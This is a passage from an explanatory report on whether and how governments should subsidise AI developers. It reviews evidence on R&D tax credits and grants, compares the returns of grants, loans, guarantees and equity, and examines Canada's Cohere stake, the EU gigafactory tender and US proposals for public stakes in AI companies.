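The large-company figure is also an assumption rather than a measurement. The economists used the weakest response statistically consistent with their results for smaller companies. An earlier draft, *Do tax incentives increase firm innovation?* (2020), used a slightly weaker response and arrived at £1.50 of research per pound instead of £1.91. That draft also estimated that companies with easier access to finance responded only about a third as strongly as the whole sample.

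Dechezleprêtre and colleagues also found spillovers. When tax relief led a company to do more research, other companies working on similar technology patented more. But this effect appeared only in fields with up to about 200 companies. The economists had expected this limit because one company's research is unlikely to have a measurable influence on a large field. AI is a very large field, so the study cannot show how much other AI companies would gain.

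### Grants for energy research

Howell (2017), in *Financing Innovation*, studied grants that the US Department of Energy gave to small companies. Officials ranked the applicants, and Howell compared those just above the cut-off for an award with those just below it.

An early-stage grant, recently worth about $150,000, roughly doubled a company's chance of later raising venture capital, from 10% to 19% in Howell's 2014 draft, *Financing Constraints as Barriers to Innovation*. The grant also increased patenting and revenue, with larger effects for companies that were short of money. At $150,000 each, 100 grants would cost $15 million and lead nine more companies to raise venture capital, or about $1.7 million per additional company.

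Larger follow-up grants, by contrast, had no measurable effect apart from a small increase in patents, Howell reports in NBER's *Mechanisms and Impacts of Innovation Policy*. Almost 40% of the companies that won an early grant did not apply for a second, and Howell found evidence that the weaker companies were more likely to apply. A promising company may have better ways to raise money by then.

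Grants seem to help companies through the money itself, rather than by signalling to investors that experts think well of them. Howell found that signalling probably did not explain the results. In a study of European research grants, Santoleri and colleagues found that companies that received a "quality stamp" without any money did no better afterwards.

Bloom, Van Reenen and Williams (2019) reviewed the wider evidence in *A Toolkit of Policies to Promote Innovation* and concluded that research tax credits and direct public funding are the most productive policies in the short run. In the longer run, they expect more from increasing the supply of skilled people, for example by admitting more immigrants or training more scientists. They consider the evidence stronger for tax credits than for grants, and they advise against patent boxes, which tax income from patents at a lower rate. Like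 a cut in the corporate tax rate, a patent box rewards inventions that companies have already made as well as new ones.

### Do these results apply to leading AI developers?

Unlike the companies that gained most in these studies, leading AI developers can raise billions of dollars from private investors, so a grant or tax credit is less likely to decide whether their research goes ahead. No comparable study has measured what a subsidy to a leading AI developer achieved.

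Many of these developers also keep their best methods secret, which reduces what others can learn from them. Some knowledge still spreads because employees change jobs, rivals study each other's products, and some companies publish their models for anyone to use. But a company that keeps most of the benefit of its research needs less help to pay for it.

A subsidy may also raise researchers' pay instead of the amount of research, if developers are all trying to hire the same few experienced AI researchers. Dechezleprêtre and colleagues thought this was a minor problem in Britain because inventors can move there from abroad. Such moves help the country that attracts the inventors but take them away from another.

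The effect on tax revenue is harder to predict, because AI products may replace workers whose wages are taxed more heavily than profits. Suppose a company replaces an employee who earns $80,000 with an AI service that costs $20,000. If tax takes 30% of wages, the government loses $24,000. The company's profit rises by $60,000, which brings in $12,600 at the 21% federal corporate rate. If half the price of the service is profit for the AI developer, tax on that profit adds $2,100.

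The government is then $9,300 worse off, although the economy produces the same output at a lower cost. The government recovers the loss if the employee finds another job paying at least $31,000. Whether AI increases tax revenue therefore depends heavily on what happens to the people it replaces, and a successful product could reduce revenue for some time.

The strongest argument for public support is that AI could raise productivity in nearly every industry. Canada's economy produces roughly C$3 trillion a year, so even a 0.01% increase would add about C$300 million. If governments collected a third of that, they would receive about C$100 million a year, enough to cover the interest on well over C$1 billion of borrowing.

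But a country can get most of these gains by using AI that someone else developed. A Canadian hospital can buy an American model, just as it buys American software. A subsidy might add to these gains by helping a product suit local needs better or reach the market sooner.

Some research also has little commercial value to the company that does it. One example is testing AI models for dangers, because every developer and user can benefit from the results. Innovation Growth Lab's *Measuring the Social Returns of R&D Investment* (2026) cites estimated returns of 140% to 210% for public research outside defence. These estimates support funding open research much more than funding one company's private work, since publicly funded researchers usually publish their results.

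### How loans, guarantees and shares change the return

A government can recover a grant only through additional tax revenue. If it lends money or buys shares instead, it may also get money back directly from the company.

Suppose an AI company needs $100 million and has a 60% chance of failing, a 30% chance of holding its value and a 10% chance of becoming ten times as valuable. The table shows the government's gain or loss in present value, before any tax revenue. If the company repays a government loan, the government earns $15 million more than the loan costs it. If the company fails, the lender recovers $20 million. Under the guarantee, the government receives a $5 million fee and, if the company fails, covers a bank's $80 million loss.

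| Support | Company fails | Holds its value | Grows tenfold | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grant | −$100 million | −$100 million | −$100 million | −$100 million |
| Loan | −$80 million | +$15 million | +$15 million | −$42 million |
| Guarantee | −$75 million | +$5 million | +$5 million | −$43 million |
| Shares | −$100 million | No gain or loss | +$900 million | +$30 million |

The loan and the guarantee cost the government about the same on average, although the guarantee requires no money at the start. Shares do best on average because the government gets part of a large success, whereas a lender gets only interest. But the government makes a profit in just one case out of ten. If the chance of tenfold growth were 5% and the chance of failure 65%, the government would lose an average of $20 million. Nobody can estimate those chances precisely for an AI company.

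The but-for share also affects these forms of support differently. If the company's activity would produce tax worth $50 million on average and the but-for share is 30%, every row gains an expected $15 million. The grant still loses $85 million. The shares gain $45 million in total, two-thirds of which would come even if the company could have raised all its money privately.

Buying shares may not be a subsidy if the government pays the same price as private investors. Private investors' expected profit compensates them for risk, and taxpayers take the same risk when the government invests. The purchase becomes a subsidy if the government pays too much or accepts worse terms. This is a real danger because the weakest companies have reason to seek public money that comes with conditions, which the strongest can turn down. Owning shares also gives the government a financial interest in a company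 that it may have to regulate.

### Canada's stake in Cohere

In October 2026, Canada committed to buying up to C$1.6 billion of shares in Cohere, a Toronto company that builds AI models for businesses and governments. That is about US$1.14 billion, according to Chang (2026) in *Canada invests CAD1.6 billion in Cohere to build AI independence*. The government will pay in stages and has not yet spent the full amount.

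The Prime Minister of Canada's *Canada announces landmark investment in Cohere to scale secure, sovereign AI* (2026) describes the purchase as a commercial investment alongside private companies, including the chipmaker NVIDIA. Cohere must create at least 1,000 technical jobs in Canada by 2030, commit at least C$1.7 billion to additional computing there and keep its headquarters in the country. It must also invest in Canadian research partnerships, but the announcement sets no minimum for this.

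The job requirement may not change Cohere's hiring much. Cohere has already pledged to create 1,500 jobs and spend C$4 billion on research, according to MobileSyrup's *Cohere pledges to invest $4 billion into R&D, create 1,500 jobs* (2026). The two job figures may cover different kinds of work, but a requirement below what a company already plans has little effect unless those plans fail.

Tax on the jobs would repay the investment slowly. If 1,000 employees earned C$150,000 each and a third of their pay went to tax, governments would collect C$50 million a year, or about 3% of the C$1.6 billion investment. This assumes that none of the employees would otherwise have had a similar job in Canada. Some might have left for the United States, but others would probably have worked for another Canadian employer.

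The financial return therefore depends mainly on the shares. Rieger (2026), in *Canada to invest $1.6 billion in AI firm Cohere*, cites an earlier newspaper report that Cohere was negotiating to raise money at a valuation of US$20 billion. At that price, the government's full investment would buy a little under 6% of the company. To match a borrowing cost of 4% a year over ten years, the stake would have to gain 48%. Cohere would then have to be worth nearly US$30 billion, or more if it had issued new shares in the meantime.

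It is unclear how much of Cohere's growth will result from the government's investment. Potter (2026) reports in *Ottawa's $1.6 billion stake in Cohere comes with a promise* that the government's share purchase is part of a financing round that could reach C$7 billion. If private investors would have supplied the government's portion too, the public still owns shares that may gain value, but it cannot credit the investment with Cohere's jobs and research.

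The Canadian government's main argument is that the investment would increase independence by giving Canadian organisations a domestic supplier and more control over sensitive data. This is a legitimate public benefit, somewhat like insurance, that neither tax revenue nor the share price would fully measure. No one has evaluated the investment's effects yet, since the government announced it only weeks ago.

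### Europe's AI gigafactories

The European Union is supporting computing rather than a particular developer. In July 2026 it invited companies to bid to build seven "gigafactories", very large data centres for AI, according to Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies* (2026).

Reported costs for the EU's seven planned AI gigafactories range from €1 billion to €30 billion because they cover different things. Stan (2026), in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI 'gigafactories' in a €30bn bid*, gives €30 billion for the whole plan, including private investment, and about €1 billion committed by the EU. BNN Bloomberg's *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories* (2026) reports €10 billion of funding on offer.

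Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU's AI Gigafactories* (2026) sets out the tender's terms. The EU has committed €1 billion from its current budget and plans another €4 billion, but that depends on its next budget, which it has yet to adopt. Member states must at least match both amounts, which brings the public total to €10 billion. Only about €2 billion of that does not depend on the next EU budget.

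Companies must finance construction themselves, and public authorities promise to buy computing time once the sites open. The EU's share of these purchases can equal up to 17% of the cost of the computing equipment. An equal contribution from member states would bring the public share to as much as 34%.

The size of the subsidy depends on what the computing time is worth. Suppose public authorities agree to buy €1 billion of computing time from a gigafactory. If they could have bought the same computing elsewhere for €700 million, the subsidy is €300 million. If they need all of it and pay the market price, there is no direct subsidy, though the company still gains a guaranteed customer and can probably borrow more cheaply. The price of computing tends to fall as chips improve, so a price that looks fair at signing may be too high a few years later.

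This arrangement protects taxpayers better than a grant if a site never opens, but it does not ensure that European developers use the rest of the capacity. Open Future points out that the tender allows global cloud companies to be major customers. The group sees a conflict with the EU's aim of relying less on those companies, although their business could make the sites easier to finance.

The evidence on small companies suggests that some of the publicly bought computing time should go to universities and young companies that cannot afford their own. This would resemble Howell's early-stage grants more than a tax break for a large developer. The benefit would still depend on whether the recipients lacked computing rather than customers or skilled staff. The gigafactories have not been built yet, so nobody has evaluated their effects.

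### Proposals for public stakes in US developers

The US debate in mid-2026 was about whether the public should own part of the largest AI companies. President Donald Trump said in June that the government might take stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes* (2026). PYMNTS's *Both Left and Right in Washington Eye Public Equity Stakes* (2026) reported that Senator Bernie Sanders was also interested.

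One proposal was for OpenAI to donate shares to a public wealth fund. In July, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (Moon, 2026) described a report that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had suggested a 5% stake in each leading developer. These were only proposals, so they have no results to evaluate.

Donated shares would be the reverse of a subsidy, because the companies would be giving something to the public. The government would not need to know whether its support had changed a company's decisions, unless it gave the companies tax breaks, contracts or lighter regulation in return.

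Corporate tax already takes 21 cents of each dollar of taxable profit. A 5% stake would add only about 4 cents, which is 5% of the remaining 79 cents. But the government could sell the shares as soon as they rose in value, whereas immediate write-offs can postpone the tax for years.
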